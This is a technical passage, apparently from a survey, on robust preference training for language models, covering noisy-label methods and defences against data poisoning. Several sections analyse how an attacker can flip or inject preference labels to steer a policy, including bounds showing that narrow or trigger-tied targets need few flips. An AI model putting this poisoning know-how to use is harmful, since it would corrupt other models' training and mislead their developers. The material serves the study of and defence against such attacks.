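On the unmodified HH-RLHF data, Hölder-DPO estimates that about 25% of labels are wrong. Random variation in sincere labels can produce such a figure. Suppose that one response in every pair is preferred with probability 70%, and no labels are corrupted. A perfectly calibrated model would give an estimate of 13.5% at a = 2. Training at a = 2 pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the estimate would move towards 30%, the share of sincere minority votes. The 25% is better read as the share of labels that disagree with the fitted model. Discarding the flagged labels did raise win rates for every loss tested, so the flags are useful even if many of those labels were sincere.

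### What a redescending loss costs

A loss whose pull rises and then falls is not convex, so training can settle at different solutions depending on where it starts. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example reverses 100 labels with a feature difference of 5, leaving 900 honest comparisons with a difference of 1.

| Loss | 5% reversed | 10% reversed, starting at 0 | 10% reversed, starting at the true weight |
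|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.18 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Square loss | 0.94 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Hölder-DPO, a = 2 | grows without limit | −0.12 | grows without limit |

At 10%, the square loss no longer has a solution near the true weight. Hölder-DPO learns the correct sign only if training starts from a weight above 0.12. DPO-style training normally starts at zero because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. Every label then has p = 0.5, so the loss counts all labels equally and those with large feature differences determine the direction of training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* instead starts from an ordinary DPO fit, but here that fit gives a weight of −0.05, which is also below 0.12.

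An attacker can exploit the way Dr. DPO downweights high-loss comparisons. Yang and colleagues point out that once a model fits targeted flips, the honest comparisons that contradict them have high loss, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight. Near-ties are also vulnerable, because every redescending loss in the table of pulls keeps a substantial pull at p = 0.5.

A loss that limits the pull of wrong labels also limits the pull of correct labels that contradict a general pattern. Suppose a model has learned from most of its data that detailed answers are better, but 100 correct labels favour a short refusal on a rare dangerous topic. If the model gives each of those labels a probability of 1%, their combined pull is 99 under DPO, 2 under the square loss and 0.06 under Hölder-DPO with a = 2. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that Hölder-DPO treats the majority opinion as the truth and minority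 opinions as noise, and they advise against using it where minority views matter.

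## Removing or down-weighting suspect comparisons

A redescending loss applies one fixed formula to every label, while other methods assess each comparison separately. Some discard suspect comparisons, some give each comparison its own outlier term, and others estimate the probability that each label is correct. Most of these methods assess a label only by how well it fits the model, so they often treat an honest minority vote as corrupted.

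### Trimmed maximum likelihood

The simplest rule is to discard the labels that the model finds least likely. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, analyse this rule for several kinds of regression, including logistic regression, and Mandal and colleagues apply it to preference data. Their version works as follows:

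1. Start with all the weights θ at zero.
2. Keep the (1 − ε)n comparisons whose labels are likeliest under the current θ.
3. Refit θ to those comparisons by logistic regression, with a cap on the length of θ.
4. If the refit improved the likelihood by more than a small threshold, go back to step 2 and choose again from the whole dataset. Otherwise stop.

Finding the best subset is hard in general, and this procedure can stop before reaching it. It still reaches an approximate *stationary point*, a θ from which a small step towards the true weights would barely improve the fit to the retained labels. Awasthi and colleagues prove that every such point is close to the true weights. For logistic regression, the error is at most of order ε log(1/ε), even under strong contamination of the labels. At ε = 1%, this bound is 0.046 times an unspecified constant. No method can achieve an error smaller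 than order ε.

The proof matches any corrupted labels the algorithm keeps with an equal number of clean ones it must have discarded. The corrupted labels must fit at least as well as the clean ones, because otherwise swapping the two groups would raise the likelihood. When the features have no heavy tails, a small group of clean comparisons cannot have a very large total loss, so neither can the corrupted ones the algorithm kept. This limits how far they can move θ, while the clean majority pulls θ back more strongly the further it is from its true value.

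The theorem needs ε to be below an unspecified constant and n to be at least of order d/ε², which is 10 million comparisons for 1,000 features and ε = 1%. To turn the estimate into a policy guarantee, Mandal and colleagues also require the coverage ξ to be at least 5ε. If each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, feature differences have length at most 2 and ξ cannot exceed 4/d. With 1,000 features, ε can then be at most 0.08%. (If the attacker can edit features too, a filter on the features has to come first.)

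The earlier one-feature example has a true weight of 1, with 950 comparisons that have a feature difference of 1 and 50 that have a difference of 5. The table gives the fitted weight when all labels are honest and when an attacker reverses the labels of those 50.

| Share trimmed | All labels honest | 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 3% | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.50 | 1.22 |

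Trimming 5% removes exactly the reversed labels, because they contradict the largest predicted differences, and it recovers the true weight. But if the attacker reverses 100 labels with a difference of 5, leaving 900 honest comparisons, the first ordinary fit has a weight of −0.05. Under that fit, the reversed labels are more probable than the honest majority, so trimming 10% discards 100 honest labels instead. The weight then settles at −0.11, further from the truth than without trimming. The same algorithm would stay at the true weight if it started there. The theorem rules out such wrong fixed points only for small enough ε, and 10% is evidently too large for these data.

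### Trimming an honest minority

Trimming the least likely labels can exaggerate a preference even when no labels are corrupted. Suppose 100 annotators label one comparison honestly, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. The fitted model gives A the higher probability, so each label for B is less likely than each label for A. Trimming 10% therefore removes ten B labels, which raises the estimated probability of preferring A from 60% to 60/90, or 67%, and the estimated reward difference from 0.41 to 0.69. The next round removes the same ten labels, so the algorithm stops.

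In a single group of identical comparisons where the minority answer holds at least a share ε of the labels, trimming raises the majority answer's share from q to q/(1 − ε) once the model favours that answer. This is the highest clean share that Huber contamination allows, so trimming in effect assumes that every corrupted label favoured the minority. The data cannot refute this assumption, and the resulting error is no larger than the bias floor permits, but the assumption is wrong when the annotators are honest.

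Near-ties are less stable. With a 52–48 split, the algorithm can settle at 52/90 = 58% or 42/90 = 47%, depending on which labels it happens to discard in the first round, when all are equally likely. In one-sided comparisons, the few contrary labels are the least likely in the dataset, so trimming removes them first. The remaining labels are unanimous, and only the cap on θ keeps the estimate finite. Fleisig and colleagues found that filters that screen whole annotators also remove honest annotators with minority views.

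ROPO, from 2024, was an early use of trimming on language models. Its training procedure chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each comparison, with the total fixed. Liang and colleagues prove that the best weights are all 0 or 1, so the method drops a preset share of comparisons, normally the 20% with the highest loss, and alternates this with training on the rest. It replaces most of the DPO loss with the sigmoid loss, which better separates flipped labels from the others. On a summarization dataset with artificial flips, 60% of the top fifth by loss had flipped labels, compared with 34% under the DPO loss. Even with the better loss, the researchers had not flipped 40% of the discarded labels.

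The filter added little in their ablation. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, a Mistral model's win rate was 82.7% with DPO, 86.3% with the new loss alone and 88.1% with both the new loss and the filter. Without artificial flips, the filter added 0.25 points.

### A separate outlier term for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose R3M, which keeps every comparison but gives each one an adjustable term δ. The term is added to the margin z, and the method charges for its size:

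−log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|.

This charge is an ℓ1 penalty, which sets most of the terms to exactly zero if λ is large enough. For a given reward model, the best δ has a closed form:

δ = max(0, log((1 − λ)/λ) − z).

R3M caps each label's pull at λ. If the model gives a label a probability of at least 1 − λ, δ is zero and the label has its usual pull. If the probability is lower, δ raises the adjusted probability to exactly 1 − λ, which leaves a pull of λ. With λ = 0.5, a label with probability 1% has a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.99.

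R3M caps a comparison's pull but does not shrink it as the contradiction grows, so it gives less protection than the square loss against labels that contradict confident predictions. In return, the problem stays convex for a linear reward, so training cannot get stuck at a stationary point that is not a global minimum. In the example with 5% of labels reversed, λ = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for logistic regression. R3M still reduces the influence of honest minorities, so it estimates the majority share in the 60–40 split as 67% at λ = 0.5 and 80% at λ = 0.3.

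Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward estimate is consistent as long as the number of outliers, s, grows more slowly than the dataset, as it would if 10,000 comparisons contained 100 outliers and a million contained 1,000. Their bound on the squared error is of order (s + D)/(γ²n), where n is the number of comparisons and D is the number of prompt–answer pairs. If the corruption rate ε = s/n stays constant, some bias remains however large the dataset is.

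The theorem sets the penalty to 1/n in an objective that averages the log-likelihood over n comparisons, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. Raising any δ by one unit then adds 1 to the penalty and lowers the loss by less than 1, so every δ is zero and R3M reduces to plain maximum likelihood. The bound is valid, but it is not evidence that the outlier terms help or that they find the corrupted labels.

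The evidence for R3M's terms comes from experiments that fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two public datasets without adding noise. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. R3M had a win rate of 64.1% on dialogue and 62.1% on summarization, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for DPO. A simpler baseline, which trained DPO once, dropped comparisons with small learned reward differences and trained again, had win rates of 55.1% on dialogue and 62.6% on summarization.

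R3M assigned nonzero terms to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons, which came from HH-RLHF. Hölder-DPO and Cleanlab gave much higher figures for that dataset, 25% and 39% respectively. R3M's figure depends largely on λ, so it should not be read as a noise rate.

Corruption of the clearest comparisons was much harder to resist. When the researchers reversed the labels on the quarter of comparisons in each batch with the largest true reward differences, R3M reached 16–26% of the return from training on the true reward across three simulated robot tasks, and ordinary training reached 8–21%.

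### Estimating the probability that each label is right

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, treat the correctness of each label as unknown and estimate it during training, much as Dawid and Skene did for annotators. Let p be the model's probability for the stored label and c the annotator's reliability, the chance that a label from that person is right. RE-PO alternates between two steps:

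1. Compute the probability that each label is right, w = pc / [pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)].
2. Train the policy on the loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p), and move each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels.

With c = 0.9, a label with p = 0.5 gets w = 0.9, and one with p = 0.01 gets w = 0.08. A label's influence is w − p, which falls from 0.40 to 0.07 and approaches zero as p does, so RE-PO is redescending. With one reliability for the whole dataset, RE-PO amounts to forward correction with a flip rate of 1 − c estimated during training.

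Fitting the flip rate is difficult because noisy annotators and near-ties can produce the same labels. If a group of identical comparisons splits 60–40 in favor of A, full updates settle on an estimated preference for A of about 62% when the starting reliability is 0.9, but about 68% when it is 0.75. Cao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their convergence theorem by assuming that the model already matches the true preferences perfectly, in which case the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

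The RE-PO paper reports results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with reference answers and the win rate is corrected for answer length. The original training data had no annotator identifiers, so RE-PO used a single reliability value for all labels. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rate was 28.5% with DPO, 28.1% with the debiased loss, 30.1% with Hölder-DPO and 35.5% with RE-PO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, RE-PO improved on DPO by 3.3 points.

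RE-PO's seven-point gain on Mistral depended on a starting reliability of 0.9. Starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave 31.4%, 31.1% and 30.9%, all less than three points above DPO. On MultiPref, which identifies 227 annotators, RE-PO could fit a separate reliability for each annotator, and it beat DPO by 3.0 points on Mistral and 4.4 on Llama 3.

### Distributionally robust methods do the opposite

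Some methods with "robust" in their names give suspect comparisons *more* weight. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) want a model to work for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data, for example because they live in another region. They choose the policy that minimizes the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the training data. Of their two methods, WDPO measures that distance with the Wasserstein metric and KLDPO with the KL divergence.

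The worst nearby distribution gives more weight to comparisons the model gets wrong. When distance is measured by KL divergence, this distribution multiplies each comparison's weight by a factor proportional to exp(loss/T), where the temperature T depends on the allowed distance. Because the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, this factor is p^(−1/T). At T = 2, a label with probability 1% gets about ten times the weight of one with probability 99%. This helps if the unlikely labels come from an underrepresented group whose preferences will matter after deployment, but it amplifies the attack if they come from an attacker. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of this approach.

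Dr. DPO is in effect a soft form of trimming. Like trimmed maximum likelihood, it searches for the most favourable version of the data, because its formula picks the nearby distribution with the highest log-likelihood. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* nevertheless describes it as optimizing against worst-case scenarios. The formula weights each comparison by p^(1/β′), where p is the label's probability, so at β′ = 2 a label with probability 1% gets a tenth of the weight of one with 99%. *TPO* (2026) also classifies Dr. DPO separately from WDPO and KLDPO, placing it under preference noise and them under distribution shift.

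When 60% of uncorrupted labels favor A, KLDPO with T = 2 fits a 57% preference for A, while Dr. DPO with β′ = 2 fits 69%. KLDPO gives unlikely labels more weight and Dr. DPO gives them less. No single set of weights can do both, so a developer has to decide whether those labels represent future users or errors.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which takes the worst case over the preference probabilities alone and treats prompts and answers as reliable. The method is aimed at noisy labels, but it weakens the fitted preferences without trying to correct the errors. If 60% of labels favor one answer and the worst case may move that share by up to five points, the fitted preference falls to 55%, whether the errors had raised or lowered the share.

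### Removing labels works better than reversing them

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data before training. Five criteria for suspect labels came in two versions, one that removes the flagged comparisons and one that reverses their labels:

- GPT-4o scores the rejected answer higher.
- Eight reward models trained on the dataset itself give the comparison one of the smallest average reward gaps.
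- All six members of a committee of public reward models disagree with the label.
- More than half of that committee disagree with it.
- The difference in instruction-following difficulty between the preferred and the rejected answer is among the smallest in the dataset. (The difficulty score is high when the prompt does little to help a model predict the answer.)

The other three methods only remove data, based on prompt complexity, prompt diversity or difficulty. For each method and each of four datasets, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores for three of the criteria.

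| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Reward gap: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap: reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
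| GPT-4o: reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removal scored higher than reversal in 16 of the 20 combinations of the five criteria and four datasets. Removal beat training on the original data in 13 cases, while reversal did so in only three. Of the 13 methods, only removal by committee majority improved the score on every dataset. This method also raised the score on all four datasets when Yeh and Li trained with the debiased loss instead of DPO, so cleaning can help even when the loss is corrected. With four other base models, removal by committee majority improved the score in 11 of 16 cases.

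Simple counting explains part of the difference. Reversing ten honest minority labels in the 60–40 example raises the estimate to 70%, whereas removing them raises it to 67%. Reversing flagged labels fixes more errors than it introduces only if more than half of those labels are wrong. Yeh and Li also read 50 flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2 and found many with vague prompts or missing information. Neither answer to such a prompt may be worth learning from, in which case reversing the label does not help.

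Reversing a suspect label can work when the evidence is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trains one reward model repeatedly with human-verified data, then reverses a label only when two reward models are consistent. It reports 92% agreement on the pairs it reversed and 86% on those it kept.

The benchmark has no true labels, so it cannot measure how many flagged labels were wrong. Its scores come from a reward model, which may favour data that other reward models selected. Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o judged the cleaned model's answers at least as good as the original model's, but this measure is lenient because it counts ties as successes. Reversing labels by committee majority scored 55% on this measure on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though it halved the average reward.

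### Choosing how much to remove

Most of these methods need a threshold, and tuning it usually requires some trusted measure of success. For the two criteria that rank comparisons, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the comparisons and reported the best result. Someone without a reliable evaluator could not tell which share was best, and the best share varied between datasets. On UltraFeedback, removing comparisons with small reward gaps lowered the average reward at all four settings. Liang and colleagues, who list the preset share as a limitation of ROPO, recommend 20% because published noise rates are often between 20% and 30%, but those rates include a good deal of honest disagreement.

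If the model is refitted at several thresholds, a sharp change in the weight followed by a slow rise suggests that the filter has removed the labels that conflict with the rest. In the earlier table with 5% of labels reversed, trimming the first 5% raises the weight by 0.82, and trimming the next 5% raises it by only 0.22, the same as trimming 5% from honest data. This pattern does not appear if the corrupted labels resemble honest minority votes.

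A developer can also count how many labels contradict a model trained on other data. Suppose the model predicts a 95% preference on each of 1,000 comparisons. About 50 honest labels should contradict it. If 120 do, the extra 70 suggest corruption or an overconfident model. Removing all 120 would also delete the 50 honest ones. Having new annotators relabel all 120 would cost $60 at 50 cents each, and would show whether the model or the stored labels were wrong.

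When each comparison has several labels, researchers can check directly what a filter removes. *PLC-DPO*, which also corrects labels by their estimated probability of being right, divides 10,461 MultiPref comparisons into three groups: those where annotators were unanimous, those where a minority dissented and those where a tie was the most common label. If a filter flags mainly comparisons from the last two groups, it is detecting disagreement, and a lower threshold will remove fewer honest votes.

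## Protecting DPO against deliberately chosen flips

An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse can do about seven times as much damage as the same number of random reversals. In their defence paper, Yang and colleagues reversed 48,000 of 160,000 training labels (30%) from SHP, the dataset built from Reddit votes, and trained a log-linear DPO policy on the result. They measured its KL divergence from the policy DPO learns from the original labels, using 100 candidate answers per prompt. The divergence was 0.041 when they chose labels at random, 0.155 when they chose the comparisons with the largest feature differences, and 0.289 when they chose labels to steer training towards a particular target policy.

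Each reversed label pushes the policy's parameters in a direction that depends on the features of the two answers. Pushes in unrelated directions mostly cancel, so 10,000 of them add up to only about √10,000 = 100 times the length of one. An attacker who picks comparisons whose pushes point the same way can get close to 10,000 times. Random reversals also push, on average, against whatever most labels favour, and this effect doesn't cancel. It shrinks the margins. A developer who knows the flip rate can undo this with the debiased loss, but chosen flips have no common rate to correct for.

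### A flip shifts the gradient by a constant

In log-linear DPO the margin is z = β⟨θ − θ₀, v⟩, where θ₀ is the reference policy's parameter and v is the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. The DPO loss satisfies ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, so reversing the label adds exactly z to it. Since z is linear in θ, the change in the gradient is the same wherever training has got to:

∇ℓ(−z) − ∇ℓ(z) = ∇z = βv.

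The original label pulls with strength σ(−z), and the reversed label pulls the opposite way with strength σ(z). These strengths always sum to 1, so a flip changes the net pull by 1 whatever the value of z. At z = 4, the flip removes a pull of 0.02 and adds an opposing pull of 0.98, while at z = 0 it removes 0.5 and adds 0.5. A set of flips therefore adds a fixed slope to the loss and leaves its curvature unchanged.

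In their attack paper, Yang and colleagues prove the identity and extend it to linear reward models and neural policies. For a linear reward model, the shift is v instead of βv, but a separate step then uses the reward to train the final policy. For a neural policy, the shift is β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and this difference changes as the network trains.

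### The minimum number of flips

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a target policy with parameter θ†. Let g be the sum of the clean comparisons' gradients at θ†, plus the gradient of any regularization term. Training can end there only if the flips cancel this sum:

g + β · (sum of v over the flipped comparisons) = 0.

Each flip contributes at most 2β if no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, so K flips contribute at most 2βK, which gives

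K ≥ ‖g‖/(2β).

With n = 100,000 comparisons and an average gradient of length 0.02 at the target, ‖g‖ is 2,000. At β = 0.1 the attacker needs at least 2,000/0.2 = 10,000 flips, a tenth of the dataset. The true minimum is often higher, since the bound assumes that all the shifts have the maximum length and point the same way. If no feature difference is longer than 0.5, the bound rises to 40,000 flips. An attacker who accepts a remaining gradient of length t at the target needs at least (‖g‖ − t)/(2β) flips.

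For a fixed g, a smaller β raises the bound. However, the clean gradients contain the same factor β, so halving β roughly halves ‖g‖ and gives a developer little protection.

The bound also depends heavily on the target. At the policy that clean training would reach, g is zero, so targets close to it may take very few flips. Suppose a target differs from that policy only on one topic with 100 comparisons, whose features do not overlap with the others. Only those 100 gradients can be out of balance, and each has length at most 2β, so the bound cannot exceed 100 flips, or 0.1% of the dataset. (Behaviour tied to a rare trigger in the prompt can be cheaper still.)

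### Certificates against K flips

The attack paper also gives two conditions under which no choice of K flips can reach a given target exactly. Each compares ‖g‖ with the length of the longest total shift that K flips could produce. If the attacker is allowed a tolerance t, ‖g‖ − t replaces ‖g‖ in both conditions.

The *spectral certificate* requires ‖g‖ > √K · ‖V‖, where V is the matrix whose columns are the shifts βv and ‖V‖ is its largest singular value. ‖V‖ equals β√(nΛ), where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of vvᵀ. In the example above, the certificate rules out every attack with fewer than 4,000/Λ flips. That is 40,000 flips if Λ = 0.1, four times the earlier length bound, but only 4,000 if Λ = 1, in which case the length bound is better.

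The *coherence certificate* uses the largest cosine similarity c, ignoring sign, between any two shifts, and the length B of the longest shift. It requires

‖g‖² > B²(K + cK(K − 1)).

At c = 1, this bound reduces to the length bound. With B = 0.2 and c = 0.25, it rules out attacks with up to almost 20,000 flips in the example. Yang and colleagues found c = 0.807 in a random subset of 401 SHP comparisons, which would lower the figure to about 11,100. Because c is a maximum over all pairs, it is close to 1 whenever a dataset contains two nearly identical comparisons.

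A developer can compute V from attacked data, because flips change only the signs of its columns, but computing g requires clean labels. The certificates are therefore best used on a trusted copy of the dataset, to show how many later flips it could withstand for a given target. If a certificate fails, an attack may or may not exist. Deciding whether one does means checking whether some subset of fixed vectors has a prescribed sum, which is NP-hard in general.

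Approximate attacks can still work well. Yang and colleagues developed a lattice-based method for small datasets and a faster greedy method for large ones. Both assume the attacker knows the features and all the labels. In the SHP experiment with 48,000 flips, the greedy method left only 9.4% of the target gradient uncancelled. It did much worse when it could flip only a small share of the labels. On samples of 6,000 comparisons from SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, flipping 5% of the labels left 67–70% of the gradient uncancelled, while flipping 30% left 10–17%.

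### Injecting comparisons instead

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* analyses an attacker who adds comparisons and can write answers with any desired feature difference. It assumes that DPO has an extra penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². If the target lies at distance D from θ₀, the attacker must add at least about

λD²/0.278 − n

comparisons to reach it. The constant comes from the product of a comparison's margin and its pull, zσ(−z), which measures how strongly the comparison moves the policy from the reference towards the target. This product never exceeds 0.278. Subtracting n allows for the possibility that every clean comparison already helps the attacker as much as it can.

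With λ = 1 and D = 10, an attacker who starts from an empty dataset needs about 360 comparisons. If the dataset already contains 100,000 clean comparisons, the lower bound is negative and gives no guarantee. The theorem that DPO is harder to poison than RLHF when the target is far from the reference uses the same bound, so it has the same weakness on large datasets.

The paper's upper bound grows in proportion to n, but it only gives a number of injections that is sufficient. The attack paper's summary is stronger than the theorem because it says the attacker needs to add comparisons in proportion to the dataset. That requirement is still a reasonable expectation when the clean data oppose the target. Suppose each clean label has a margin of −1 at the target and the penalty is negligible. Each clean comparison then contributes −0.73, and an injected one can contribute at most 0.278, so the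 attacker must add about 2.6 comparisons for every clean one. Flipping a label changes its comparison's contribution by 1, so flipping 73% of the labels would have the same effect.

### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Since the size of a flip's effect is known before training, a defender can limit the possible damage without working out which labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues' defence paper, from October 2026, introduces Trim-K, which works as follows:

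1. Choose K, an upper limit on the number of flips.
2. Give every comparison an *impact score*, s = β‖v‖.
3. Remove the K comparisons with the highest scores.
4. Run ordinary DPO on the rest.

Reversing a label turns v into −v, which has the same length, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot influence which comparisons Trim-K removes. Such an attacker can influence which comparisons are removed when trimming by likelihood. Because Trim-K's scores don't depend on which answer won, it is also no more likely to delete minority votes than majority votes among comparisons with equal scores. The drawback is that Trim-K removes comparisons with large feature differences, which are often the most informative.

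Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but multiplies the loss of each of the top K by exp(−(K + 1 − r)/T), where r is the comparison's rank. Yang and colleagues used K = 48,000 and a temperature T of 20,000, which gives the highest-ranked comparison a weight of 0.09 and the one ranked 24,000th a weight of 0.30. The method approaches Trim-K as T falls and plain DPO as T rises.

The analysis compares the gradient that the defender actually uses with the average gradient of the full clean dataset. The difference has two parts:

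- *Defence bias* is the change that trimming would cause even if all the labels were clean. For Trim-K it is at most (Kδ + S)/n, where S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the highest score that remains.
- *Surviving attack* is the effect of flips among the remaining comparisons, which is at most Kδ/(n − K).

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons have a score of 0.2, the others have a score of 0.02, and K = 10,000. Without a defence, flips can shift the average gradient by up to S/n = 0.02. Trim-K cuts the surviving attack to at most 0.0022, but its defence bias may be as large as 0.022. These limits add up to 0.024, which is worse than the 0.02 without a defence. The combined limit is worse for any set of scores, because the limit on defence bias already includes S/n, the worst case for plain DPO. Trim-K can therefore help only when its actual bias is well below that limit,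 as it is when the remaining comparisons have nearly the same average gradient as the full dataset.

A second theorem bounds the policy error in terms of the gradient error. If training stays within a bounded region, the distance between the learned parameters and those of clean DPO is at most the gradient error divided by m, the smallest curvature of the loss. The KL divergence is at most half the square of that distance. With 384 features and β = 1, as in the SHP experiment, m cannot exceed 0.0026. A gradient error of 0.1 then allows a divergence of about 740, whereas the measured values were below 0.4 for Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K, so the bound is far too loose to predict them. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² raises the curvature to m + λ but biases the policy towards the reference.

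### Results with 30% of labels flipped

The table shows divergence from clean DPO in the SHP experiment (lower is better). The regularized versions use λ = 0.001, and the debiased loss uses the true flip rate.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
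| Regularized DPO | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularized Trim-K | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Regularized Soft-Trim-K | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Debiased loss | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K's best result, a fall from 0.155 to 0.018, occurs when the attacker ranks comparisons exactly as the defender does. Trim-K then deletes every flipped label. The remaining 0.018 is entirely bias from the defence, since trimming the same comparisons from clean data gives the same figure.

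The targeted attack does not follow that ranking. Trim-K removed 48,000 comparisons, but these included only 42% of the attack's flips, so the share of flipped labels fell from 30% to 25%. The other 27,768 comparisons it removed were correctly labelled and had large feature differences, and the policy ended up further from clean DPO than with no defence.

Regularization accounts for most of the improvement against targeted flips. Alone, it reduces the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowers it by a further 9%, to 0.118. With regularization, removing the same number of comparisons at random gave a higher divergence than Trim-K in all ten trials, by 0.009 on average.

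The regularized result looks weaker when measured by parameter distance. The attacker's target was the mirror image of the clean solution on the other side of the reference policy. The target was 40.3 from the clean solution, so the reference was about 20.2 from it. Regularized Trim-K finished 21.2 from the clean solution. By this measure, the defence stopped the attacker from moving the model far beyond the reference, but the model ended no closer to the clean solution than where it started, at the reference. WDPO and KLDPO had the lowest divergences under the targeted attack, but they already had divergences of 0.096 and 0.089 on clean data.

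The debiased loss was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, even though it was given the correct flip rate in both cases. The loss assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly. When they are not, the extra weight it gives to labels that contradict the model's confident predictions amplifies the attack.

Defences also do more harm than good when the attack is small. The tests on 6,000 comparisons measured divergence over just the two answers in each held-out comparison. With 5% targeted flips on SHP, divergence was 0.015 for plain DPO, 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.030 for all the regularized methods. Across the three datasets and budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, Trim-K without regularization did worse than plain DPO in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other.

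### When K is wrong

The guarantee no longer applies if K is below the true number of flips, and Trim-K discards useful data if K is too high. Setting K to 48,000 on entirely clean SHP labels produced a divergence of 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K.

Yang and colleagues also fixed a targeted attack at 20% of the labels and varied the defender's K from 0 to 32% of the dataset. On HH-RLHF, Trim-K's divergence rose from 0.082 to 0.110 as K increased, while regularized Trim-K's stayed between 0.063 and 0.064. When they chose K by closeness to the clean policy on held-out data, only 15 of 36 choices were at least the true 20%. The K that works best is therefore often too small for the guarantee to hold, and a developer without a clean policy could not choose K this way.

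Access records are a better basis for K. If the least trusted contractor supplied 3% of the labels, K = 0.03n covers every label that contractor could have flipped. At budgets this small, plain DPO did better than trimming against the targeted attack tested in the experiments, so trimming makes sense mainly when a few comparisons have much higher impact scores than the rest.

For neural policies, the scores change during training and the proofs no longer apply. Yang and colleagues tested a small network with eight hidden units on top of frozen SHP features, again with 30% targeted flips. The divergence was 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for regularized DPO and 0.115 for regularized Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. Fine-tuning a whole language model also changes the features, which stayed fixed in all of these experiments.

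## Estimating a reward when the features may be corrupted too

Reversing a label only changes the sign of the feature difference v, but an attacker who can edit stored answers can also change its length and direction. Work on language models often leaves out this threat. Fujisawa and colleagues, for example, consider only label flips. They cite an earlier proof that DPO is robust to noise in the answers, but edits chosen by an attacker can do far more harm than noise.

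A single comparison with corrupted features can badly distort the estimated reward. Suppose that a reward has one feature with a true weight of 1, and that 1,000 honest comparisons each have a feature difference of 1. If an attacker adds one comparison with a difference of 100 and labels the worse answer as preferred, logistic regression fits a weight of 0.54. With a difference of 500, the weight falls to about zero. Each comparison's contribution to the gradient is its prediction error, which is never more than 1, multiplied by its feature difference, so a large difference gives one comparison a large influence.

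The earlier defences do not reliably help here. When the fitted weight is near zero, the edited label has a probability of 54% and every honest label about 50%, so trimming by likelihood keeps the edited comparison. Under the square loss, that label has a strong influence near zero, so training that starts there stays there. As Awasthi and colleagues point out, a label's likelihood is a poor guide to corruption once the features can be wrong too. Trim-K also loses its main advantage, because it ranks comparisons by a length that an edit changes.

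In an experiment from *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), the outliers had reversed labels and inflated features. As the number of features grew, ordinary logistic regression eventually misclassified nearly all the clean test examples.

### Why a length limit is not enough

In high dimensions, an attacker can distort an estimate without using unusually long vectors, so discarding comparisons with a very long v doesn't prevent the attack. The simplest example is estimating the average of many vectors after an attacker has replaced a share ε of them. Suppose the clean vectors follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of d = 4,096 directions. A typical clean vector lies about √d = 64 from the true mean, because the small deviations in each direction add up. An attacker can therefore place 1% of the vectors at distance 64 from the mean, all in the same direction,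 and none of them will have an unusual length. Together they move the average by 0.01 × 64 = 0.64.

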